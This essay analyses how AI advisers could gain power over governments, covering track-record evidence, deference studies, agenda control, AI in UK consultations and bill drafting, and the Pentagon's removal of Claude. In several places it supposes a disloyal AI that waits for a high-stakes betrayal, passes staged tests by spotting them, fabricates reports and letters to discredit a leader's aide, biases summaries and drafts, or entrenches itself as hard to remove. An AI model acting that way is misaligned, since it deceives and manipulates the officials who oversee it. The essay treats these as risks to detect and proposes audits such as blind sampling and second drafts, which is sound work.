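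The model fits AI less well in some respects. A human subordinate puts in less effort when he expects his boss to overrule him, so bosses sometimes don't interfere, to keep him motivated. An AI system need not put in less effort when someone checks its work, so a leader could check as much as her time allows. More importantly, both parties in the model know how far their interests agree. A leader with an AI adviser would have to estimate α, and the most readily available evidence is how well the AI's past advice turned out.

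### What a track record can prove

Past success is good evidence of ability, but it may be very poor evidence of loyalty. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that her new adviser is sound and always gives good advice, a 30 per cent chance that it is incompetent and right only 70 per cent of the time, and a 10 per cent chance that it is able but disloyal. A disloyal adviser of this kind gives the same good advice as a sound one until a decision is important enough to be worth a betrayal. These figures are invented, but the difference between what past success shows about ability and what it shows about loyalty does not depend much on the exact numbers.

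After each correct call on a routine matter, the leader should multiply the probability of each of the three kinds of adviser by the chance that an adviser of that kind would have got the call right, then rescale the results so that they add up to 100 per cent. An incompetent adviser has a 0.7 chance of getting each call right, so the chance of getting 20 right in a row is 0.7^20, or about 0.0008.

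| Correct calls in a row | Sound | Incompetent | Disloyal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 5 | 80% | 7% | 13% |
| 10 | 85% | 1% | 14% |
| 20 | 86% | 0.03% | 14% |

Twenty correct calls all but rule out incompetence, but they also raise the probability of disloyalty from 10 to about 14 per cent, although the adviser has done nothing wrong. A sound adviser and a disloyal one would both get these 20 calls right, so the record is no help in distinguishing them. As incompetence becomes less likely, the probabilities of the other two rise in proportion, and the odds of sound to disloyal stay at six to one however long the run continues.

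The leader will probably not feel that her risk has risen. After 20 successes, the chance that the adviser will get the next routine call right has risen from 91 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. The chance of good advice on the decision that a disloyal adviser is waiting for has risen only from 81 to 86 per cent. If she judges that decision by the routine ones, she will be far too confident.

She could learn more from situations in which sound and disloyal advisers would act differently. For example, she might stage a decision that looks important enough for a disloyal adviser to betray her. If a disloyal adviser would do so half the time, passing one such test lowers the probability of disloyalty from 14 to about 8 per cent, and passing three independent tests lowers it to 2 per cent. AI systems are easier to test this way than human advisers, because developers can run the same system through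 thousands of staged decisions before anyone relies on it. But even a disloyal system will pass every time if it can tell staged decisions from real ones, and then the results are as uninformative about its loyalty as the 20 routine calls were.

The example assumes that the disloyal adviser is perfectly patient, which makes it harder to detect. A system that also pursued small gains along the way would make recommendations that a sound adviser would not, and someone might notice. The example also gives the leader better feedback than leaders get in government, where it can take years to find out whether advice was good, and where nobody sees what would have happened under the other policy. A leader in government may therefore find it hard to rule out incompetence, let alone disloyalty.

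### Whether leaders would trust a misaligned system

Some people who work on AI safety expect powerful misaligned AI systems to be extremely persuasive, mainly because people will benefit from trusting them. They mean systems that outperform people at every job that can be done from a computer. Governments would adopt such systems because they are useful. If a politician ignored a system's warning about an infrastructure bill and the state then had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs, the politician would listen the next time. Colleagues who insisted on checking everything would fall behind, so even sceptics would come under pressure to trust the advice.

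A false claim would then look like all the true ones. Suppose the system tells the politician that one of her oldest advisers is secretly working against her. Her chief of staff has noticed that the adviser is often away. A think tank publishes a report critical of his record, and constituents write to demand something he told her to ignore. AI systems produced the report and some of the letters, so evidence that seems to come from several sources really comes from one. When she asks the system to defend him, it makes a weak case. She has accepted many surprising claims from it before, nearly all of them true, so she has no particular reason to doubt this one.

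The argument requires only that an AI could sometimes persuade a leader of a claim a little outside what she would normally believe, not that it could make people believe absurd things. She would have to be on her guard over every decision, because the AI has to succeed on only a few.

One reply is that governments already live with biased experts. Technical advisers often exaggerate the threats their field studies, and some have political leanings. Politicians trust some too much and others too little. This leads to bad policy, but the experts have not captured any democracy. On this view, AI advisers would cause similar trouble. It would become much worse only if leaders could no longer follow events even with help from opposing advisers, and if the simple default choices had become catastrophic. Developers would probably also control what their systems said on the gravest questions, such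 as whether those systems were misaligned.

Proponents of the original argument reply that human advisers have been tolerable for two reasons that may not last. It was hard for any one adviser to influence many decision-makers, and the leader still did most of the important thinking, such as judging whether a claim was true, asking what the adviser stood to gain from it and listening to people who disagreed. A strong AI system would be more like a trusted strategist and a private secretary combined, and would also summarise much of what the leader reads. As it took over more of her thinking, she would become less able to judge it.

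In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) offer some independent support for the point about numbers. They warn of a "monoculture of advice", in which many people consult the same system or similar ones, so their decisions go wrong together. They do not think this uniformity is inevitable, since people may use different systems, ask different questions or distrust the answers. Human experts with different biases partly correct one another, which is one reason governments can tolerate them. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno also observe that human advisers work within structures that hold them accountable, whereas an AI system has no professional responsibility and bears no liability.

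The two sides largely agree. The sceptical reply was about systems not much more capable than human experts, and for those the comparison with biased experts seems right. The sceptic accepts that leaders would be strongly tempted to defer to much abler systems on every question of strategy, and objects mainly to calling this persuasion, since the system's competence would be the reason they defer. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the two sides disagree about how close e will come to 1 and E to 0.

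The claim that leaders who trust AI advice will outcompete the rest is less secure. Firms that reject good advice may lose money and close, but politicians can reject it for years and keep their jobs because voters reward them for many other things. A leader whose position depends on a party or an army may also care more about an adviser's loyalties than its accuracy. The argument also assumes that several AI systems would not expose one another's lies, which depends on whether they have the motive and the opportunity.

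### How people use AI advice today

The best evidence on whether people defer to current systems comes from ordinary users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, all from one week in December 2025, for those that might lead a person to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

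To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. One model screened out plainly irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests. A stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe", and the researchers then studied summaries of groups of similar conversations. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of people's ratings. The screening step kept almost 90 per cent of the conversations that deserved a moderate or severe rating.

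Severe cases were rare. The most common type, in which the AI confirmed a delusion or supplied made-up information, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Users handed over many of their decisions and actions in about one in 6,000 conversations, according to BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats*. Even so, Sharma and colleagues calculate that 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 severe cases of the first type.

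Most of these ratings record a risk of harm, so the researchers also looked for signs that harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that the AI had drafted. They found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and signs of regretted or misaligned actions in 0.018 per cent. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret taking advice may never tell the AI.

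The study also measured what the researchers call authority projection, which is close to deference. In severe cases, users addressed the AI as "Master", asked its permission for everyday decisions or said that it knew better than they did. The Decoder gives the rate as about one conversation in 3,900. Users who treated the AI as an authority were also more likely to show signs of actual harm. Sharma and colleagues stress that deference is not harmful in itself, since people reasonably defer to doctors, but that it becomes harmful when it leaves people with false beliefs, or with judgements or actions at odds with their own values.

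In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, users approved of those with a moderate or severe risk more often than average. Approval was also above average where users had apparently adopted false beliefs, but well below average where they had apparently acted against their own values. People seem to notice bad advice when they regret following it but not when it has changed what they believe, so a leader's satisfaction with her adviser would be a poor safeguard against being misled.

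In the same sample, conversations with a moderate or severe risk became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not establish why, but one possible reason is a change in the kind of people who leave ratings.

None of this measures how heads of government behave. The risk was concentrated in personal matters, with moderate or severe risk in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and under 1 per cent of those on software development. Many of the users at greatest risk were isolated or in distress, while a leader has staff, opponents and journalists who will question a strange decision. The study also covers one company's product and treats each conversation separately, so it cannot show how trust builds over months of good advice.

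The results of an experiment on choosing between AI advisers are less worrying. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people in the United States and Britain a questionnaire about their values, then showed them three AI advisers' replies to eight everyday dilemmas. One adviser recommended the option that the person's values favoured and gave reasons based on those values. Another recommended the same option for reasons the person cared less about. The third appealed to the person's values but recommended the opposite option. For example, it might advise someone who valued friendship above achievement to miss a friend's party, on the grounds that a lasting friendship does not require overextending oneself.

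Participants said they would ask the adviser that shared their values but recommended a different option in 40 per cent of cases. They chose the adviser that matched both their values and the option those values favoured in 31 per cent, and the one that matched only the option in 29 per cent. People may like to hear an alternative put in terms they accept. An adviser with its own aims could exploit this by recommending what it wants and justifying it by what the leader cares about. But Park and colleagues did not measure whether anyone changed their mind, so the result does not show that people would follow the advice they chose to hear.

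The preference for the third adviser disappeared when participants considered the same advisers for new tasks. Participants also became more reluctant to use any adviser as the AI's role grew. They turned down all three in 12 per cent of cases when they would only consult the adviser, 27 per cent when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38 per cent when it would act on their behalf. Those with the strongest value preferences were the most likely to refuse help when consulting or drafting. The choices were hypothetical and the advisers had no record of success, so the experiment cannot show how much a long run of good advice would reduce this caution.

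This reluctance may protect leaders less than it seems. A leader who would never let an AI system act for her might still approve its recommendations one by one, and if she rarely examined them, the results would be much the same. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno similarly argue that a human "in the loop" needs the time, information and incentive to disagree, or the approval becomes a formality.

Some political leaders consult chatbots. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens Industri that he quite often used ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat for a second opinion, the Guardian reported in August 2025. Earlier that year, New Scientist used freedom of information law to obtain ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on.

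Neither case amounts to deference. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno use the term "AI delegation" only for cases where someone adopts an AI's recommendation in a consequential decision with little checking, little comparison with alternatives, or less thought of their own. They conclude that existing studies do not yet show this to be widespread, because most record what people intend or report and few observe what people do. To find it among leaders, researchers would need to compare the AI's advice with the decisions that followed and know what else the leaders had read.

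## Shaping decisions through information, drafts and options

Officials can steer a minister by choosing which options she sees, even if she takes nothing they say on trust. Suppose there are 20 ways to reform a regulator, and an official sends her only the three he likes best. She studies all three and picks her favourite. If her preferences are unrelated to his, on average she gets about her fifth choice of the 20 and he gets his second. If she had seen the full list, she would have picked her first choice, and he would have got his tenth or eleventh on average.

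The official has agenda-setting power, or power over which options people consider and in what order. He has not changed what the minister wants, told her anything false or asked her to defer to him. An AI system could have the same power without a record of good advice if people read what it sorts, summarises or drafts.

### How the order of votes can decide the result

The order in which people vote can matter as much as the list of options. Suppose that three committee members rank options A, B and C like this:

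| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The majorities run in a circle, so each option beats one of the others and loses to the other. If the committee votes on two options first and then puts the winner against the third, the chair can produce any result:

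| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| C against A | C | C against B | B |
| A against B | A | A against C | C |

The option introduced last wins every time. The chair can even get the committee to adopt an option when every member prefers another. Suppose there is a fourth option, D, which each voter ranks immediately below B. The chair puts B against A, then the winner against C, then the winner of that vote against D. A beats B, C beats A, and D beats C with the votes of voters 1 and 2. The committee adopts D, although all three members prefer B.

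These rankings are contrived, but the problem is general when options differ in more than one respect, as budgets do when they vary in both tax and defence spending. Richard McKelvey's *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976) proved this for voters who prefer whatever is closest to their ideal, and his *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979) extended the proof to much more varied preferences. Between almost any two options there is a chain of proposals, each of which would beat the one before in a majority vote. A chair can therefore reach virtually any result, including, as McKelvey notes, results that every voter likes less than some alternative.

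There is some evidence that controlling the agenda works on real people. Plott and Levine (1978), in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, studied the question when their flying club had to choose a fleet of aircraft by majority vote at one meeting, with a few hundred possible fleets still under consideration. They concluded that in some circumstances a person can control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda, though they did not know how broad those circumstances were. Cohen, Levine and Plott (1978) then ran an experiment that let members talk to one another, and the agenda was still a predominant factor in the group's choice.

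### Limits on the chair's power

The theorem describes what a chair could do under very favourable conditions. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) lists several: the chair must know everyone's preferences, voters must be willing to vote for a proposal they only barely prefer, and they must vote for whichever option they like better at each step, without thinking about what comes next.

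Voters who do think ahead can upset the chair's plan. Suppose the chair wants A and announces that B will face C, and the winner will face A. Voter 2 likes B best, but she can see that B would then lose to A, her last choice, while C would beat A. So she votes for C in the first round, and C wins both votes. A chair who expects this can still get A by starting with C against A and keeping B for last. Everyone can see that B would beat C in the final vote but lose to A, so the first vote is really a choice between B and A, and voter 3 backs A to stop B from winning.

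In this small example, then, foresight changes the order the chair needs but doesn't remove the chair's power. Foresight does rule out the worst results. According to Feld and colleagues, Shepsle and Weingast showed in 1984 that a chair who must announce the whole agenda in advance cannot reach any option that the status quo "covers". Ignoring ties, one option covers another if it beats both that option and everything that option beats. If B is the status quo, it covers D, because B beats D and also beats C, the only option that D beats. When voters look ahead, the agenda that led to D now leads to A.

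This protection depends on the voters knowing the agenda. If the chair reveals one proposal at a time, voters cannot look ahead and can only vote for what they prefer at each step.

Parliaments in the British and American tradition normally add another protection by bringing the status quo into the voting last. Whatever survives the earlier rounds must then win a majority against leaving things as they are. If B is the status quo, only A can replace it, whatever order the chair chooses for the other options. Other rules restrict which proposals can be voted on against each other, for instance by giving each subject to one committee or requiring amendments to be relevant to the bill. These rules make majority decisions more stable than McKelvey's theorem suggests, though they also give some power to whoever applies them.

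Feld and colleagues measure how far voters are from having a common centre by the size of the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every line with no more than half the voters on either side of it. When the yolk is small, moving the result away from the centre takes either a very long series of votes or one whose proposals swing wildly back and forth, and a committee would probably notice both.

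AI could make some of the chair's conditions easier to meet by estimating members' preferences from their speeches and past votes, then searching thousands of possible agendas. Members could use similar software to predict an agenda's outcome if they received the agenda early enough.

### Take-it-or-leave-it proposals

When the status quo is voted on last, the best a chair can do is pick the proposal he likes most among those that would beat it. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studied this situation with a proposer, such as a school superintendent, who wants a large budget and is the only person allowed to put one to the voters.

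Suppose spending is 0 if the proposal fails. The deciding voter wants 4, the proposer wants 10, and the voter prefers whichever amount is closer to her ideal. She will accept anything up to 8, because 8 is no further from 4 than 0 is. The proposer therefore asks for 8 and gets it, though the voter wanted half that amount.

The result depends heavily on what happens if she refuses:

| Spending if the proposal fails | Most she will accept | Result |
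|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 |

When the fallback is between 0 and 4, the worse it is for the voter, the better the result for the proposer. In the last row, the voter would like to cut spending from 6 to 4, but the proposer never offers that cut.

Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement voters will approve, even though the old bridge's condition doesn't affect how large the new one should be. They also doubted a popular plan to control American government spending by making agencies justify their budgets from zero. If Congress was too busy to examine each budget, the threat of having no programme at all could help an agency get a larger budget.

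Manipulating the order of votes often fails once voters see where it leads, but the proposer in this model has power even over a voter who understands everything. A second proposal would help her, because 4 would beat 8 if somebody else could put it to the vote. Romer and Rosenthal left open whether competition between proposers would remove this power or only reduce it.

In their model, the law fixes the fallback and the voter knows what it is, whereas a minister often learns from a briefing what will happen if she does nothing. If the true fallback is 2 but the briefing convinces her that it is 0, she will accept 8 when she should have accepted no more than 6. An AI system that drafts both the briefing and the only bill ready before a deadline could influence both her view of the fallback and the proposal put to her. But AI can also write drafts quickly, so a minister could ask for several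 more in an afternoon. That would weaken the first drafter's position, provided the new drafts came from a different system.

### AI between consultation and statute

In Britain, a new policy often starts with a consultation, in which the government publishes questions and anyone can answer. Officials sort the answers into themes, ministers choose between options, lawyers draft a bill, and Parliament amends it and votes. AI is now used at several of these stages.

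A review of the water industry in England and Wales is the best-documented case. The UK government press release *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* says that an AI tool called Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses into themes in about two hours, at a cost of £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results, and staff separately read the responses from stakeholders in detail. The Independent Water Commission's *Independent Commission for Water* says that the responses and other evidence informed the commission's recommendations, and that the UK and Welsh governments would then consult on proposals, including possible legislation. The UK government credits the tool with helping to speed up its decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator, but does not claim that the tool changed the decision.

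*Consult Evaluation* (2025), by the Incubator for AI, the government team that built Consult, describes how the tool works. Consult first generates a long list of themes from all the answers to a question. The officials running the consultation decide which themes to keep, and can edit them or add their own. Consult then assigns each answer to one or more themes, and a dashboard shows how often each theme appeared.

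The list of themes leaves the most room for steering. Suppose that 30 per cent of answers object to higher bills and 20 per cent object to sewage in rivers. Bills come top if they have a single theme, but sewage comes top if the list splits the objections to bills into three themes of 10 per cent each, even though every answer is still under a correct heading. Officials can merge the three themes, but only if they notice that the themes belong together.

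Most of the published tests concern the later step of assigning answers to themes. According to the press release, Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of experts almost 83 per cent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55 per cent of the time. This comparison favours Consult because it could match either group. On a standard accuracy score that runs from 0 to 1, Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, and the groups scored 0.74 against each other, so Consult's lead was smaller but still respectable.

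The Incubator for AI also tested Consult on a consultation about health and disability benefits, where 125 people reviewed 87,738 answers. The reviewers kept the tool's choice of themes for 73 per cent of answers and found that 4.5 per cent fitted no theme on the list. They took a median of 19 seconds per answer. At that pace, 22 hours would be enough to check about 4,200 answers.

These reviewers saw the tool's choices before making their own, which may have made them more likely to agree. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) tested a similar tool both with and without showing reviewers its output first. When people worked without seeing the output, the tool found about 75 per cent of the themes they found, and scored 0.75 for assigning answers to themes. When people started from its output and corrected it, the figures were 90 per cent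 and 0.93. The two tests used different consultation questions, so the tool's influence on reviewers may not explain the whole gap, but the lower figures better indicate how the tool performs by itself.

AI also helps to prepare what officials and ministers read. At its peak, a government tool called Redbox helped 5,330 officials with work such as summarising long documents and drafting briefing notes. The government has since moved towards commercial products such as Microsoft Copilot. Dunn (2026) reports in the *New Statesman* article *The silent coup* that the government used AI to analyse departments' bids for money in the 2025 Spending Review. This brings AI close to the choice between options, because the review divides money between schools, hospitals, housing and other services. But the analysis could have been anything from a summary to a ranking of the bids, and ministers fight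 over the results either way.

Dunn also reports that an act of Parliament contains text written by a language model. He heard this from officials who work on bringing AI into government and who had decided not to make it public. Such text might be a routine definition or a clause that determines who pays a tax, so its presence alone is weak evidence of how much power the model had.

In *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that other countries use AI for related work. Italy's Senate uses it to group similar amendments and flag possible attempts at delay, and Italy's Chamber of Deputies has backed a project that summarises amendments and checks bills against drafting standards. Brazil's Chamber of Deputies uses a programme called Ulysses to analyse and classify legislative material, and is adding an internal chatbot and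 making outside AI models easier for staff to use. The office that drafts New Zealand's laws has tested AI for first drafts of the notes that explain each clause.

The Italian case is the closest to the voting examples. If the software groups amendments as duplicates and a committee votes only once on each group, an amendment with one important difference might never get its own vote. Staff can prevent this by comparing the texts themselves, and the Senate presents the tool as an aid to that comparison.

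All these cases show that AI systems have access to government decision-making, but none shows a system, or a person using one, steering a decision towards a particular goal. Dunn writes of "a quiet handing over of control", but his examples are mostly about the use of AI, and showing control would require evidence about outcomes.

### How steering could be detected

Any summary leaves things out, and human officials also disagree about themes. A pattern of omissions or wording would be evidence of steering if it kept favouring the same side and independent workers did not reproduce it.

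In a consultation, someone outside the team running the tool can draw a random sample of the original responses and read them without seeing the tool's themes. This need not take long, because a random sample of 59 responses has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one that raises a theme found in 5 per cent of all responses. For a theme found in 1 per cent, the sample has to be about 300 for the same chance. The Department for Transport already has reviewers read a random sample to check that the tool has not missed a main theme.

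Skewed theme frequencies are harder to detect than a missing theme. With a sample of 1,000 responses, the estimate for a theme that appears in 30 per cent of responses has a margin of error of about three percentage points. An error of ten points in the tool's reported share for that theme would stand out, but an error of one point would not, and it might still be enough to change which of two closely matched themes came first.

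Outsiders also need access to the responses. In *Independent Water Commission*, a minister's written answer to Parliament in October, Hardy (2025) said that it was up to the Commission whether to publish the submissions it had received. It helps that the code for Consult is public, but Consult relies on language models, and outsiders cannot tell from the code how a model will judge a particular response.

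A sample also cannot reveal steering that happens before the responses arrive. Stokel-Walker warns that foreign states could flood a consultation with plausible machine-written submissions, and a random sample would then consist mostly of those submissions. Chris Schmitz, a researcher at the Hertie School in Berlin whom he interviewed, suggests letting each citizen "say one thing". A government could also ask a random selection of the public the same questions and compare the answers.

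For a bill, the equivalent check is to give a second drafter the same instructions and evidence without showing them the first draft. The two versions will differ in many harmless ways, so a reviewer has to look for differences that change who pays, who decides or who is exempt. Small differences can have large effects. In Estonia, an AI error-finder built by a member of the public drew attention to a flaw in legislation that cost the state about €2 million a month in tax from online casinos.

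One difference between the AI's draft and another version proves little, because any draft has to favour somebody. If each difference were equally likely to go either way, the chance that the AI's version would favour a particular company in all ten of ten bills would be about one in a thousand. Even then, the cause might be the model's training data or a badly written instruction rather than anyone's plan. Reviewers could learn more by swapping the companies' names in the evidence and asking for a new draft. If the new draft still favours the company with the same name, the facts of the case do not explain the advantage.

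A second drafter who uses the same model may reproduce the same bias, so the comparison needs a different model or a person who works without one. Doing this for every bill would use up much of the time and money that AI saves, but a government could do it for the most important bills and a random selection of others. The government would also need a record of which text AI wrote. Ruth Fox, director of the Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, told Stokel-Walker that there should be rules on what officials declare, and when. Without such rules, members of Parliament who don't know that an AI wrote a clause have no reason to ask for a second draft of it.

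## Becoming too costly to remove

A person or system is indispensable when removing it would do an institution more harm than the institution is willing to accept. For example, a government that found a bias in its drafting software would normally stop using it, but it might not if nobody else could write the drafts in time, or if the change would halt half a ministry's work. Unlike an adviser that depends on a leader's trust, an indispensable system can stay in place even after people have stopped trusting it.

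### What makes someone hard to replace

The American sociologist Richard Emerson gave an influential account of dependence in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). A's dependence on B grows as A wants what B provides more, and shrinks as A has more other places to get it. B's power over A equals A's dependence on B. A hospital with only one oxygen supplier depends heavily on it. If a second supplier opens nearby, the hospital still needs as much oxygen but depends far less on either company.

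Dependence is usually mutual, because the supplier also needs the hospital's money. Emerson described four ways the weaker side can reduce the imbalance. It can learn to want less of what the supplier provides, find other sources, organize with the supplier's other customers, or give the supplier something else it values, such as status. Governments that buy AI can often find other sources, since several companies sell similar systems.

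David Hickson and four colleagues applied similar ideas to departments inside an organisation in *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* (1971). In their theory, a department gains power by coping with uncertainties that would otherwise disrupt everyone else, especially if its work is central and nobody else can easily do it. Centrality depends on how many other departments its work is connected to, and on how quickly and badly the organisation's output would suffer if the department stopped working. A factory's payroll office, for example, is connected to every other department, but production could continue for a while without it.

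The best-known example comes from the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied France's state tobacco factories in *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon* (1964). Rules covered almost everything there except machine breakdowns. Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, so the production workers depended on them, and the supervisors did not know enough to check their work. The maintenance workers kept their methods to themselves, and the written instructions for the machines disappeared from the factories. The maintenance workers had no formal authority over the production workers, who still took care not to offend them.

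Crozier thought that experts tend to lose this kind of power over time, because people need them less once they turn their knowledge into rules that others can follow. The maintenance workers avoided this by leaving nothing in writing. Software that only one AI system could understand and repair would make a ministry similarly dependent on that system, even if nobody had planned it. The ministry could test for this by asking a programmer or a rival system to make a repair.

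### Why being needed is not control

Dependence gives someone power over decisions only if they can withhold or bias their service and are willing to use that threat to achieve some goal. A surgeon who would never turn away a patient may be irreplaceable and still have no say over the hospital's budget.

A supplier can demand only so much by threatening to withdraw, because the customer does better to replace it if meeting its demands would cost more. Each threat also gives the customer a reason to look for alternatives, so a supplier that often makes threats may end up with less power than it started with. A system that secretly biased its work would avoid this problem unless people noticed, and even then they might find it too expensive to remove.

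Controlling an institution means reliably settling its important decisions, which takes more than being hard to remove. Crozier's maintenance workers could decide when a machine would run again, but not what the tobacco monopoly charged for cigarettes.

### How the Pentagon came to rely on Claude

In 2026 the United States Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) removed Anthropic's Claude from its systems after a dispute over how the military could use it. The department had already built Claude into intelligence and planning work. The case is an unusually well-documented attempt by a government to remove an AI system that its staff relied on.

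The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

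Claude was on classified networks before that agreement. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* dates Anthropic's clearance, the first for any AI company, to late 2024. For more than a year, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to operate on those networks. In Emerson's terms, the department had no ready alternative for classified work, though it could create one by approving another company's model. It approved xAI's model in the last week of February 2026, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026).

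The military also used Claude for fairly central work. In CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, a source familiar with that use said Claude's main task was to look for patterns in large numbers of intelligence reports and summarise them. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, said the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day in its war with Iran, with AI doing analysis that used to take days. But Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that the department used Claude more like a chatbot than an independent agent, and that Claude could not issue commands to weapons.

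### The dispute over use limits

In autumn 2025 the department discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform. It told Anthropic to drop all its limits and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept two, which ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that lawmakers had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, replied publicly that law and policy already barred both uses.

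On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that the department had many other vendors, who "would never hold any veto power over" it. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept the clause or be declared a supply chain risk, a label that would shut it out of defence work. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

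These two threats imply opposite views of how much the department needed Claude, because the first treats Anthropic as a replaceable supplier and the second as one the department had to keep. The second threat also suggests that a government may be able to compel any indispensable company to serve it, which weakens such a company's position.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, writing "We don't need it, we don't want it". But he gave agencies that were using Claude six months to phase it out, and according to MeriTalk's *Trump Bans Federal Agencies From Using Anthropic’s AI*, Hegseth said that Anthropic would go on serving the department for up to six months. The delay suggests that the department still depended on Anthropic in Emerson's sense, which it would not have if it neither needed nor wanted the technology.

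News reports give different dates for the formal designation. Hegseth's determination is dated 3 March. Anthropic (2026) said in its appeals court brief that it received notice on 4 March, and the Pentagon announced the decision on 5 March.

In a memo of 6 March, the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave commanders 180 days, until 2 September, to remove Anthropic's products. The order covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, as well as contractors' work for the department. Only Davies could grant exemptions, and CBS News reports that she would consider them only for critical work where "no viable alternative exists". The department could therefore keep Claude where it proved indispensable.

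### How the removal went

A source close to Palantir, which hosted Claude on military networks, told Scientific American that replacing one model with another was simple. But staff then had to reconnect everything they had built around Claude. Each replacement also needed security approval, and staff had to learn the new model's typical mistakes. Kahn worried that people would keep checking for Claude's errors while its replacement made different ones.

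Forecasts of the disruption varied. Joe Saunders, head of the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months, Military Times reported. The defence manufacturer Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" on its work because it did not depend on any single supplier of language models (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*). The forecasts are compatible because Saunders was describing systems that had to be replaced and certified, while Lockheed already had other suppliers.

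Many users did not want to give Claude up. Military Times reports that some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building automated tasks with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, hoping the two sides would settle before the deadline. Developers stood to lose agents they had built to search large amounts of data. One contractor complained that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

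Anthropic did not have to organise this resistance, because people who found Claude useful had their own reasons to delay. A misaligned system that wanted to stay in place could benefit in the same way without saying anything. But the resistance had limits, and one official said staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this".

Palantir had one of the larger jobs of removing Claude. Its Maven software, which the military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting, relied on instructions and automated tasks built with Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. A source told Reuters that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of it. If Claude had left behind software that nobody else could work with, like the tobacco factories' machines without their manuals, one would expect the removal to stall here.

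On 10 September, eight days after the deadline in the March memo, Michael told reporters that all the Maven work had moved to other models months earlier. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports his estimate that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The department was late, but still much faster than Saunders's 12 to 18 months would suggest.

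In early October a spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. This was about seven months after the determination of 3 March, though MeriTalk reported it as eight months after the designation.

These reports of success come from the department. Michael also said that users of Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. He had led the failed talks with Anthropic, so he had a reason to make the change sound easy. Another official told Vincent that he could do in 20 minutes at home with Claude what took four hours on government systems. He attributed the difference to restrictions on GenAI.mil, where he could not build agents or connect the AI to his email. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the replacement models were worse.

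Civilian agencies such as the Department of Health and Human Services probably had fewer habits and less custom software to replace than the military, which had been building them up since 2024. The department had given Claude to all its staff only in December 2025, less than three months before Trump's order, under a deal that cost each agency $1 for a year. After the order, the department's deputy chief AI officer promptly told staff that it would be disabling Claude, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*.

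### Whether Anthropic could have withheld Claude

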